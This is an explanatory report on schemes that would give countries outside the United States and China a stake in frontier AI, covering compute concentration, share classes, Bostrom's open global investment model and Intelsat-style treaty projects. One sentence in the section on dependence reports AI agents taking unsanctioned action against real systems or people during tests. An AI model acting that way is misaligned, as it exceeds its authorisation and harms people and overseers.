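# Investment schemes that would give countries outside the United States and China a stake in frontier AI

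## Who builds frontier AI, and what a stake in it can mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026, a handful of companies build them. American companies lead, Chinese companies are some way behind, and no others are close. People, firms and governments in the rest of the world mostly use these systems as customers, on terms that foreign companies set and foreign governments can change.

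Researchers and policymakers have proposed several schemes to give countries outside the United States and China a stake in frontier AI, meaning a claim on the industry that brings profits, votes, guaranteed access, or some mix of these. Under some schemes, governments would buy shares in the leading companies. Under others, they would found a new developer together, trade money for chips, or pay into a fund for countries that have no money to trade. Much of the interest comes from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. If AGI arrives, a country that owns no part of the industry could lose far more than it does today.

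### How concentrated the industry is

Training and running a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips and data centres. Training sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that Chatham House, a policy institute in London, describes as the learned parameters that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without asking its developer. Some developers, such as DeepSeek in China and Meta in the United States, have released open-weight models, whose weights are published. Others keep the weights private and sell use of the model over the internet, so their customers cannot run it if the service stops.

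Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that works out national totals from customs records, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the United States has 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 and China has about 10 percent, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries. The American share is still growing, and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has about 18 percent of the world's chips by number, but many of them are weak. The Chinese figures are also less certain than the American ones because smuggling is hard to count. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million top-grade chips (or the equivalent) by the end of 2025. That range is wide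 enough to change China's total a lot, but not who is ahead.

Ownership of AI chips is about as concentrated as their location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. When Google builds a data centre in Germany, the chips are in Germany but Google still owns them. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so an investor who buys into a developer may get a claim on its models and revenue while another company owns the compute.

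Private investment is similarly concentrated. Of the $344.7 billion privately invested in AI companies in 2025, 83 percent went to the United States, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*.

| Country | Private AI investment in 2025 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 |
| China | 12.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 |
| France | 4.4 |
| Canada | 4.3 |
| India | 4.1 |
| Germany | 3.9 |
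| Saudi Arabia | 2.0 |
| Singapore | 1.8 |
| South Korea | 1.8 |
| Japan | 1.1 |

These numbers leave out state money, so they understate investment in China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The table also lists investment by the country that received it, so a Saudi purchase of American shares would appear in the American row.

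Established companies spend even more of their own money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Much of that, though not all, is for AI. The European Union hopes to raise 30 billion euros in public and private money for its programme of very large AI data centres, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). That is roughly $35 billion, or about two and a half weeks of the four American firms' expected spending.

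The United States and China account for nearly all of the computing used to train frontier models, according to the writer Dror Poleg's calculations from Epoch AI's database. Other countries also build notable models, including South Korea, which produced eight in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings. That count doesn't reflect the models' size. Chinese developers earn much less than American ones. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers. In practice, a financial stake in frontier AI therefore mostly means a stake in something American.

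The supply chain behind the chips is a partial exception. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI points out, and firms in Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the lithography machines, materials and memory that chipmakers need. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can halt the rest of the chain. Countries that host a chokepoint can use it, as well as money, to bargain.

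### Non-leading countries and middle powers

A non-leading country is any country other than the United States and China. This group is too broad for many purposes because it includes both Japan and Chad. A middle power is a non-leading country with enough capital, industry or diplomatic weight to bargain, such as Canada, Japan, France or Singapore.

Scholars disagree about what "middle power" means. International-relations writers have defined it by military and material strength, regional influence, a state's behavior in international bodies or how its diplomats describe it, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Writers on AI often use it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject that definition because it excludes countries such as Kenya,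 Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which are drafting significant AI rules. They count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence on how others use and regulate the technology. That definition suits a study of regulation, but the ability to pay matters more for investment schemes, where Kenya and Singapore face quite different choices.

Deciding whether a country hosts a frontier developer requires a threshold. Schwab and colleagues use the one in a Californian law, 10^26 calculations in training. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models, but published estimates put both companies below that threshold. Britain might have had a stronger claim than either country because its research system produced DeepMind, but Google bought the company in 2014 for around $500 million, according to Chatham House.

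### What countries depend on

Dependence here means a country's exposure to the decisions of a foreign government or company. Those decisions can affect the country's access to AI, its income from AI or its security, and a measure that protects one of these may not protect the others.

Access is the most visible of these. A hospital or tax office that runs on a foreign model needs the foreign company to keep serving it and the foreign government to keep allowing that. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its best models, though it later lifted the order. The harm from a cut-off depends on what else is available. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a country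 that loses an American model can switch to an open-weight one with little disruption, but if it is large, that country falls behind every country that kept its access.

Open weights reduce this kind of dependence, and Chatham House judges reliance on foreign open models significantly better than reliance on closed ones. But countries that use open models still depend on chip suppliers. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings observes that this leaves the project exposed to American jurisdiction even though the models will be Japanese.

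Dependence for income develops more slowly and is harder to see. If software from abroad takes over work that a country's own firms and employees used to do, the payments for that work go abroad too, and so does much of the tax on the profits. Schwab and colleagues set out the policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer absorb the disruption from AI while capturing few of the gains. That may understate the current gains. Stanford HAI finds that 61 percent of people in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, against 28 percent in the United States, presumably because they find it useful. But using the software doesn't give them a share of the seller's profit. If the seller later raises its prices, users can lose much of what they gained, while its shareholders do well.

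Security covers both what a foreign power or company might do with AI and what it might fail to prevent. A country may rely on an ally's models to defend its networks, but also fear that an attacker will use those same models, or that an accident will happen in a laboratory it has no power to inspect. Accidents are plausible. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during tests. A developer decides on a model's training and safeguards where it is based, but the harm can occur anywhere. Any other state must govern models made "by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it.

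### What a stake carries

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A shareholder has a claim on part of the profits, which the company can pay out as dividends or reinvest, which may raise the share price. Most shares also carry votes, for example on who sits on the board. But a company can issue several share classes with different rights, so that founders with a tenth of the shares hold half the votes, or outside investors get a share of the profits but no votes.

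Governments often hold shares through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned and invest public money, frequently abroad. Abu Dhabi's state-owned MGX, for example, is a partner in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025.

Ordinary shares do not include guaranteed access to frontier AI. That access might be a contract that reserves computing time, a data centre on the country's own soil, or a copy of the model's weights, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to withdraw.

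An AI developer's host country is the country whose law governs the developer and whose government can give it orders. Two of the host country's powers matter most to a foreign investor. The first is export control, a legal order that bans the supply of a good, technology or service to foreigners or requires a license for it. Such an order could limit the investor's access to the developer's AI. The second is expropriation, a government's taking of property or its value by seizure, forced sale or confiscatory tax, which could deprive the investor of the investment itself.

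An investor's share of a company's profits can differ from its share of the votes. Suppose an American AI company is worth $1 trillion and has 1,000 shares. The founders hold 100 shares with ten votes each, and the other 900 shares carry one vote each, for a total of 1,900 votes. The sovereign wealth fund of a country of ten million people buys 20 of the ordinary shares for $20 billion. This entitles the fund to 2 percent of any profits the company distributes, but gives it only about 1 percent of the votes. If the company pays $30 billion in dividends one year, the fund receives $600 million, or $60 for each inhabitant.

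Suppose the host country then places an export control on the company's newest model. The investing country's banks and hospitals lose access to it that night. The fund still owns its 20 shares and receives the next dividend on time, but its votes can't restore access, because they only influence the company's decisions and the host government made this one. A neighbouring country that owns no shares, but had earlier obtained an older model's weights and the chips to run it, carries on much as before, though it earns nothing when the company prospers.

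For $2,000 per inhabitant, the fund bought some protection for its income but none for its access. It is less clear whether the fund bought any security. A 1 percent vote will not change how a company tests its models, though a large bloc of foreign shareholders voting together conceivably could.

### The five kinds of scheme

The proposals differ in what kind of stake they try to buy and in who pays. Proposals for a jointly owned project often use Intelsat, the treaty organisation that ran communications satellites, as a precedent. Each member paid a share of Intelsat's capital, called an investment share, which also set its vote and its return. By contrast, benefit sharing gives countries that did not build AI money or resources from it, or access to it, whether or not they paid.

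| Kind of scheme | Who pays | Who owns | What the payer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the leading companies | Governments, sovereign wealth funds and private investors | Shareholders in many countries, alongside the founders | Profits, and votes if the share class has them |
| A jointly owned international project | Member states, perhaps with companies | The members together | Votes, a share of any return, and access under the project's rules |
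| A developer owned by a coalition | A group of non-leading countries | The coalition | Access to its own models and control over them, and profits if they sell |
| Capital traded for chips and access | A country with money, land or energy to offer | Depends on the deal; the AI company usually keeps the model | Chips, data centres or reserved computing, sometimes with a financial return |
| Stakes for countries that cannot pay | Richer states, AI companies or donors | A fund or trustee, or the recipient countries | Little directly; the money or access goes to the recipients |

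## Buying shares in the leading companies

The most direct way to get a stake in frontier AI is to buy shares in the companies that already build it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), bases a plan for how the world might develop AGI on this idea. Under open global investment (OGI), one or more companies build AGI, and people and governments everywhere can own part of them. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to take them over.

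The plan is deliberately modest. In a preamble to the second version of the paper, Bostrom calls OGI "basically the status quo", or more exactly a model that the status quo partly resembles. He says he is proposing it without great conviction, so that people can compare it with more radical proposals, such as a government-run project or a new international organisation. He means it only for the years before AI far exceeds human ability, after which he expects the world to need a different kind of governance.

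### The design

Bostrom describes the model most fully for a single publicly traded American company, which he calls AGI Corp. It can be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, whose charter names a public purpose and whose directors have more freedom to sacrifice profit for it. If the company is going public, it arranges the sale so that a great many people get shares. Individuals around the world buy shares, and sovereign wealth funds buy large blocks.

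Foreign governments and their citizens can buy shares too, even if the United States regards their country as a rival. Bostrom suggests a high limit on each country's stake, perhaps 20 percent. Five countries at that limit could own the whole company, so the cap is presumably meant to stop any one foreign state from dominating the company rather than to keep it American. Current American practice is much stricter. A government committee reviews foreign investments for security risks and can block a purchase or restrict the foreign owner's votes and access to information. Bostrom accepts that investors from some countries would need special waivers.

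Ideally, charities and other organisations with a duty to humanity would also hold a good part of the shares. The company would strengthen its governance beyond the norm for a large firm, for example with a board that meets more often and has its own resources for internal oversight.

The host government keeps its power to regulate. It can stop AGI Corp from releasing a product it considers unsafe, halt work on more advanced models until the company meets a safety standard, and vet technical staff to guard against spies. If AI advances very quickly, written rules will lag behind, so Bostrom suggests closer contact through regular meetings with a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. Other governments set their own rules for how people use AI in their territory.

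In return, the host government promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company also places some of its data centres abroad, which makes it harder to seize. The promises cover only property, so they do not stop the host government from restricting exports. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might refuse to sell the best AI abroad for security reasons.

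When Bostrom wrote in mid-2025, Alphabet and Meta already had publicly traded shares, although small groups held controlling stakes. OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Listing would have forced them to disclose information useful to competitors, exposed them to activist investors and perhaps weakened their founders' control. The paperwork might cost $100 million a year, a trivial amount for companies of this size. Bostrom suggested ways around these problems. A company could issue share classes that leave its founders in control, or take the form of a public benefit corporation. A listed holding company could own part of a developer that stays private, and a developer that found American rules too burdensome could list in London or Singapore.

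Anthropic has since gone public in the United States as a public benefit corporation, with share classes that leave a small group in control. Anthropic (2026) reported that its initial public offering closed in November with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $94 billion. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), it was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation and was expected to spend its first years on the market burning billions of dollars and asking investors for patience. A country that buys these shares for income may therefore wait a long time for a dividend, though it could sell them at a gain if the price rises.

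### One company or several

The model comes in two versions. In the one-company version, governments help AGI Corp get far ahead of everyone else. They might subsidise it, cut its taxes or restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips. AGI Corp could also buy its competitors, if the United States agreed not to enforce antitrust law. The safety argument for this version is that a developer with a long lead can pause to test its safeguards, while one with close rivals may lose the race by pausing, possibly to a less careful developer.

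The version with several companies is closer to the present situation. The argument for it is the usual one for competition, which is that progress is faster, customers pay less and no single company becomes too powerful. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions, because the choice depends on whether AGI is more like an ordinary technology or more like a unique danger.

Shares are worth much more to a non-leading country if one company has a monopoly than if several compete. Under competition, much of the value of AI reaches customers through lower prices, so a country gains something even if it owns nothing. A monopolist can keep far more of that value as profit, and a country without shares then pays monopoly prices and gets none of the money back. Non-leading countries' dependence on others for income is also worst in this case.

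Investors who don't know which company will win can buy some shares in each. Suppose five companies are worth $1 trillion each, and one of them will become a monopoly worth $20 trillion while the others fail. A fund that puts $5 billion into one company chosen at random has a one-in-five chance of ending up with $100 billion and otherwise loses everything. If it puts $1 billion into each company, it ends up with $20 billion whichever one wins. This only works if the fund can buy shares in every plausible winner, and some developers are still private.

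The companies need not be American. One reader objected that China protects investors less well, so a Chinese version would lack much of what makes the model attractive. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable, since a company counts as OGI only if foreign investors can reasonably trust that they will keep their rights. That is consistent, but it makes secure rights part of the definition, and whether those rights are secure is what an investor would most want to know.

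### Profits and votes

Bostrom separates profits from votes by giving AGI Corp three classes of shares. Each share earns the same profit, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. He offers these numbers only as an illustration. Anyone in the world might be able to buy Class A shares, while Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties could receive the Class C shares.

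Suppose the company issues 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B and 10 Class C.

| Class | Shares | Part of profits | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90% | 1 | 900 | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 9% | 10 | 900 | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 84.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | | 11,800 | 100% |

The Class A shareholders receive 90 percent of the profits but have only 7.6 percent of the votes. If they voted with every Class B shareholder, they would have 1,800 votes, fewer than the owner of two Class C shares has. Six Class C shares are enough to control the company, though they receive only 0.6 percent of the profits.

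A country that bought Class A shares up to the 20 percent limit would get a fifth of the profits but only 1.7 percent of the votes. A single Class C share would give it almost no profit but 8.5 percent of the votes. A country's influence therefore depends much more on which class it is allowed to buy than on how much it spends.

Bostrom sees that this gives the United States bargaining power. It could offer Class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports or join in other safety measures. Japan, whose firms supply chipmakers, might get votes this way that its money alone would not buy. But Japan would give up some of its freedom to use those supplies as leverage, which may be worth more to it than a minority vote in an American company.

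A "golden share" takes the separation further by letting its holder veto certain decisions, however few other shares they own. Bostrom counts a government-owned golden share as a mild form of nationalisation and a step away from OGI.

Anthropic's actual shares show a similar split. Public shareholders have one vote per share, but a single Class F share lets seven people, including chief executive Dario Amodei, control 50.1 percent of the votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If those seven agree, they can outvote all other shareholders combined on ordinary matters. A sovereign wealth fund could invest tens of billions of dollars in the company without changing that.

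### Why Bostrom would build on existing companies

Bostrom's first reason is that property law already exists and has a long record. A new organisation for AGI would start with untested rules and then face extraordinary pressure as the technology became more valuable. In the second version of the paper, Bostrom adds that the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and that foreign shareholders can sue in American courts to enforce this. Treaties are weaker in one respect, because Congress can override a treaty with a later law and leave the other countries with no remedy in those courts.

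This argument is reasonable for money but much weaker for access, because a shareholder whose country is hit by an export ban still owns the shares and so may have no grounds to sue.

The second reason is political. Powerful shareholders in many countries would stand to lose money if a government seized AGI Corp, so they would have a personal reason to defend it. Bostrom compares this to multinational companies taking on prominent local families as partners when they build in countries with unreliable courts. He also hopes that rival governments will be less hostile to a project they can invest in, and perhaps less eager to race against it.

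The comparison with local families supports only part of this. Those families are useful because they have influence in the country that might seize the property. For an American company, the equivalent owners are Americans. They would have good reason to resist nationalisation of the whole company, but much less reason to resist a measure that took only foreigners' shares. Foreign investors may therefore depend on American co-owners whose interests only sometimes match theirs.

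The third reason is that the world could start now. AI companies and their investors would probably prefer OGI to nationalisation or to a rival international project. It needs no treaty, and it needs little new public money because private investors and existing public funds can pay. If AGI is only a few years away, a plan that takes a decade to negotiate would arrive too late.

Anthropic's listing supports part of this argument, because a large developer opened itself to public investors without any international agreement. But OGI would differ from today's stock market by including large holdings by foreign states, including rivals, and firm American promises to respect those holdings. These are harder to achieve than buying listed shares because they still need political decisions in Washington, and OGI has no obvious advantage over a treaty in securing those decisions.

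### What other governments could do

Bostrom lists six ways in which governments other than the host could influence the companies:

1. They can buy shares, which bring profits and votes.
2. They can regulate AI products at home and shut out a company that breaks local law.
3. If the company is a public benefit corporation, they can sue in American courts when it neglects its public purpose.
4. They can put pressure on the US government through diplomacy and trade.
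5. If countries have made agreements about AI, they can use whatever remedies those agreements provide.
6. If the United States breaks its promises, they can seize data centres or other company property on their own soil as a last resort.

A government can do several of these things without owning shares. The European Union can regulate American AI because companies want to sell in its large market, and it would have that power under almost any arrangement. A small country has less leverage, because shutting out a leading developer would probably hurt its own hospitals and businesses more than the developer.

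Seizing a data centre is the only item on the list that could give a country control of AI itself. The country would get the chips and possibly a copy of a model, though the company would be very unlikely to send it updates afterwards. It could do this because the data centre is on its territory, which has little to do with who owns the company's shares. A country worried about access to AI might do better to spend its money on attracting a data centre than on buying slightly more votes.

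### Whether it would be fairer than a national project

Bostrom points out that an American national project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people, even though nationalisation can sound more democratic than private ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything.

The Gini coefficient of world wealth is about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares but only about 35 percent of all wealth. Bostrom therefore guesses that the figure for world share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. For the national project, he assumes that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. The coefficient is then 1 minus the American fraction of the world's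 population (1 − 0.042), or about 0.96. On these figures the national project is more unequal, even though he generously assumes equality among Americans.

The difference is small, and the figure for shares is a guess. Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026), in *Capitalization of the World*, come closer to a measurement. They used household surveys from 51 countries, with 4.56 billion people, to study cash income from interest, dividends, rents and private pensions. The Gini coefficient for this income was about 0.94 in 2020, down from 0.97 in 2000. About 58 percent of people in these countries had no such income, and the top 1 percent received 53 percent of it.

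Their figure isn't a direct test, because it covers more than shares. But more people probably earn a little interest or a pension than receive dividends, so the figure for shares alone could well be higher. The surveys also include few African or poorer Asian countries, where capital income is rare, and adding them would probably raise the figure too. Together, these two changes would probably close nearly all of the gap between 0.94 and 0.96.

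Using world share ownership at all is also a problem, because a stake in frontier AI mostly means shares in American companies, and Americans own most of those. Foreign investors held only 18.3 percent of American equities by value in June 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026).

If the richest tenth of foreigners divide the foreign holdings equally among themselves, a rough calculation puts the Gini coefficient at about 0.97, slightly worse than for the national project. This assumes that Americans own the other 81.7 percent and that the richest 1 percent of them hold 54 percent of that, as in Bostrom's figures. It also assumes that the poorer half of Americans own nothing and the rest share what remains equally. Different assumptions could move the result by a couple of hundredths, which is enough to reverse the order again.

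Bostrom could fairly answer that today's ownership isn't the ideal he describes. Under a fuller version of OGI, foreigners would own much more than 18 percent, and a real national project probably wouldn't treat all Americans equally. Still, the Gini coefficient gives his argument little support, and it doesn't account for nationality, which matters most here. A simpler and better argument for OGI is that foreigners would get about 18 percent of the distributed profits under present ownership and nothing under a national project.

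Even so, most of the foreign share would go to rich countries. The U.S. Treasury reports that advanced foreign economies hold $26.4 trillion of American securities of all kinds, while emerging economies hold $4.7 trillion. Bostrom concedes that each person in a poorer country would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. Governments or charities could buy shares for people in poorer countries.

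Bostrom also expects taxes on profits to make OGI more equal, because governments would spend the revenue on public services. He suggests that they could add a higher tax rate for gains above a trillion dollars, provided it stayed well short of confiscation. But the host country collects most of the tax on a company's profits, so taxation would do more to spread the gains among Americans than around the world.

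Another weakness is that Bostrom uses the same numbers to measure influence. That would make sense if every share had one vote and each vote added the same amount of influence, but not when there are several share classes. If a tiny group holds half the votes and the rest follow share ownership, an arrangement very close to Anthropic's, the distance between the Gini coefficient and 1 is halved. Bostrom's middle estimate of 0.91 for ownership then becomes about 0.955 for votes, practically the same as for the national project.

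Even a figure of 0.955 understates how unequal influence would be, because a group with just over half the votes can decide every ordinary vote. Many people also invest through funds and don't vote their shares themselves. Three fund managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. Bostrom compares this to voters delegating decisions to elected politicians. The comparison is limited because a fund's customers can move their money but usually can't elect its managers.

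American citizens have influence over AGI Corp even without owning shares, because they elect the government that can overrule it. A foreign investor may own far more of the company than a voter in Ohio does, but has no vote on who sets its safety rules or decides where it may export.

### Manhattan Project and CERN models

A "Manhattan Project for AGI" would be a single programme run by the US government, like the one that built the atomic bomb. Bostrom thinks today's AI companies and their investors would resist it, and it would need a huge amount of public money. It would also give a few people a great deal of power. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

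Under OGI, both the company and the host government would have to approve a new system before its release, which Bostrom calls a dual veto. This could prevent some reckless decisions, but other countries would have a say only if they had enough votes to affect the company's choice. In a company structured like Anthropic, the controlling group would in practice hold the company's veto.

For a non-leading country, OGI still looks better than an American national project. The United States could cut the country off under either, but under OGI the country can at least earn some of the profits.

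CERN, the European physics laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider, is a closer comparison. Its member countries fund and run it together. Bostrom accepts that a similar AGI project could be fairer than a national one and more acceptable to other major powers. But it would need a lot of government money and years of preparation, and might be too slow to compete with private companies.

Security is a harder problem. Physicists at CERN have little reason to hide their results, but a spy in an AGI laboratory could steal a model before its developers had made it safe. Bostrom thinks the danger grows if the staff come from many countries and some have diplomatic protection. This is a serious objection, though OGI has some of the same risk. If AGI Corp spreads its data centres across many countries to protect itself from seizure, it also gives thieves more places to steal its models from.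 Bostrom recommends spreading them only as far as security allows, but nobody knows how far that is.

A joint project also wouldn't stop companies or governments from building AGI on their own. Countries would have to agree separately to ban competing work, and Bostrom doubts they are ready to. The same is true of OGI, but he admits that some countries, perhaps including China, might be more willing to give up their own projects for a joint one than for an American company, even if they could buy shares in it.

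Bostrom uses the atomic bomb to show how fragile international cooperation can be. Britain helped build it, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation would continue after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology, so Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

The example supports buying shares less strongly than it seems to. The Senate did not ratify the wartime agreements as treaties, and Bostrom says ratified treaties offer somewhat more assurance. Britain also lost access to knowledge, which owning an American company might not have protected. If Britain had owned a fifth of a company that made atomic weapons, it could have kept its shares and still needed its own programme.

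Bostrom finds more in common between OGI and Intelsat, whose members also invested for a return. The main difference is that OGI would also let private individuals and companies invest. He grants that some countries could prefer an organisation like Intelsat, partly because an official partnership between governments may seem more legitimate than a foreign company.

Other countries could also prefer a treaty organisation because of tax. Suppose AGI Corp makes $100 billion in profit, foreigners own 40 percent of it, and the United States taxes the profit at 20 percent. If the company pays out the rest, the foreign owners receive $32 billion. In a treaty organisation exempt from that tax, a 40 percent stake would earn them $40 billion. The United States could offer foreign shareholders in AGI Corp the same exemption, but Bostrom thinks other countries would be more likely to win it in treaty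 negotiations.

He suggests that the two approaches could be combined, with a company set up under ordinary law first and a treaty to strengthen investors' rights later, if governments become willing to sign one. Other countries would then invest before they knew what the treaty would give them.

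## A jointly owned international project

Some writers would start with a treaty instead of a company. Governments would found one international project to build AGI and buy investment shares in it, as Intelsat's members did for communications satellites. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar argue for this model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation focused on the arrival of very advanced AI. MacAskill then worked out a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the plan unfinished and expects most of its specifics to be wrong, but thinks governments should have a concrete plan ready in case they suddenly want such a project.

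### How Intelsat worked

In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a global satellite system with other countries. It had ordinary shareholders, though the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. According to COMSAT (1978), its first share sale, in June 1964, raised about $196 million, and investors wanted more shares than it offered.

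Two months later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Each member's quota set its share of the costs, the satellites and the votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, but they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those from the US mainland to Hawaii, which raised the American quota.

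The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. On an estimated cost of $200 million, the American part came to $122 million and the British part to $16.8 million. Newcomers could take no more than 17 percent between them, with everyone else's quota shrinking in proportion, so the American quota could fall only to about 50.6 percent. (MacAskill and Hadshar start from 60.1 percent, probably a slip, because the United States could then have dropped below half.)

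Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, user charges and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could not reach that figure without the United States. The United States also needed at least one European country to agree, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them. If the committee had not agreed on certain budgets, contracts or launches after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 votes, which those three countries could supply without European support. In practice, the members agreed unanimously on most things.

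COMSAT also managed the system and placed the contracts, though the committee had to approve any above $500,000. Where bids were equally good, it was supposed to spread the work among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas.

Users paid a charge for satellite capacity, which covered running costs, depreciation and a return on the members' capital. If the charges in one year included $100 million for capital, a member with 5 percent of the capital and 5 percent of the traffic paid $5 million of this and got $5 million back. A member made money only when others used its share of the system. COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994) gives a target return of 16 to 18 percent before tax on capital used by others, and net revenue of $26 million from COMSAT's Intelsat stake in 1993. For most members, belonging to Intelsat was more like being in a cooperative than owning shares in a fast-growing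 company.

The Europeans accepted the terms of 1964 partly because the Americans promised to renegotiate them. The renegotiation produced the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973. It made each member's investment share match its actual use of the satellites. No member of the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the board divided any excess equally among the others. A separate assembly, with one vote per country, dealt with general policy. Intelsat's own staff had taken over management from COMSAT by 1979.

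Important board decisions now needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but on a board of about twenty it would have needed three allies to stop a decision from passing the second way.

| Stage | US share |
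|---|---|
| Interim agreements, 1964 | 61.0% |
| Lowest possible under the interim agreements | about 50.6% |
| Permanent agreement, 1973 | votes capped at 40% |
| March 1992 | 21.9% |
| March 1993 | 21.8% |
| March 1994 | 20.2% |
| After privatisation in 2001 | 24% (Lockheed Martin's holding) |

The last figure comes from Lockheed Martin, an American arms company that had bought COMSAT. Most of the earlier fall happened because other countries' share of the traffic grew.

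### Rivals and privatisation

Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system, and for some years the United States could enforce this. In 1965 it banned launches of rival communications satellites from its territory, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. The Soviet Union set up a competitor, Intersputnik, but it stayed small. The permanent agreement then made regional systems easier to start, and European and Arab countries built them. American regulators allowed private competitors in 1985, and the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic three years later.

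By 1999 one private company, PanAmSat, had 19 satellites, as many as Intelsat, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999). The committee wanted Intelsat to become an ordinary business, but acknowledged that the United States "can influence, but not control" it. Its bill therefore used the American market as leverage, barring Intelsat from selling directly to customers there until it privatised. The United States would also leave Intelsat if the organisation failed to privatise properly.

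Congress passed a privatisation law in 2000, as *Communication Breakdown?* recounts. Intelsat's members agreed to privatise the organisation that November, according to SpaceNews, in a year when it made $504 million on revenue of $1.1 billion. Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) dates the end of the treaty organisation to 18 July 2001, when a holding company in Bermuda took over.

Other rich countries had also lost interest by then. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price, so when it cut prices to compete on busy routes, poorer countries got the discount as well. Still, the United States had only about a fifth of the shares when it pushed for this change. It had leverage beyond its votes because it controlled who could sell to Americans, and a host country would probably have similar leverage over a jointly owned AI project.

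### MacAskill's design

MacAskill's project would have nine founding countries. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because chipmakers depend on their firms. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, although TSMC makes its chips there, because he hopes China will eventually join. China, Taiwan, the European Union and very large companies could buy in later. MacAskill admits that the founding group is unfair to most of the world's people, but he doubts that a broader one is feasible.

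The shares would go as follows:

- 52 percent to the United States.
- 15 percent to the other eight founders together.
- 23 percent for sale in stages to later members, companies and individuals.
- 10 percent to countries that stay outside but follow the rules, half of it divided equally and half by population.

A government with more than 1 percent of the investment gets a seat on the board. Companies and individuals receive profits but no votes.

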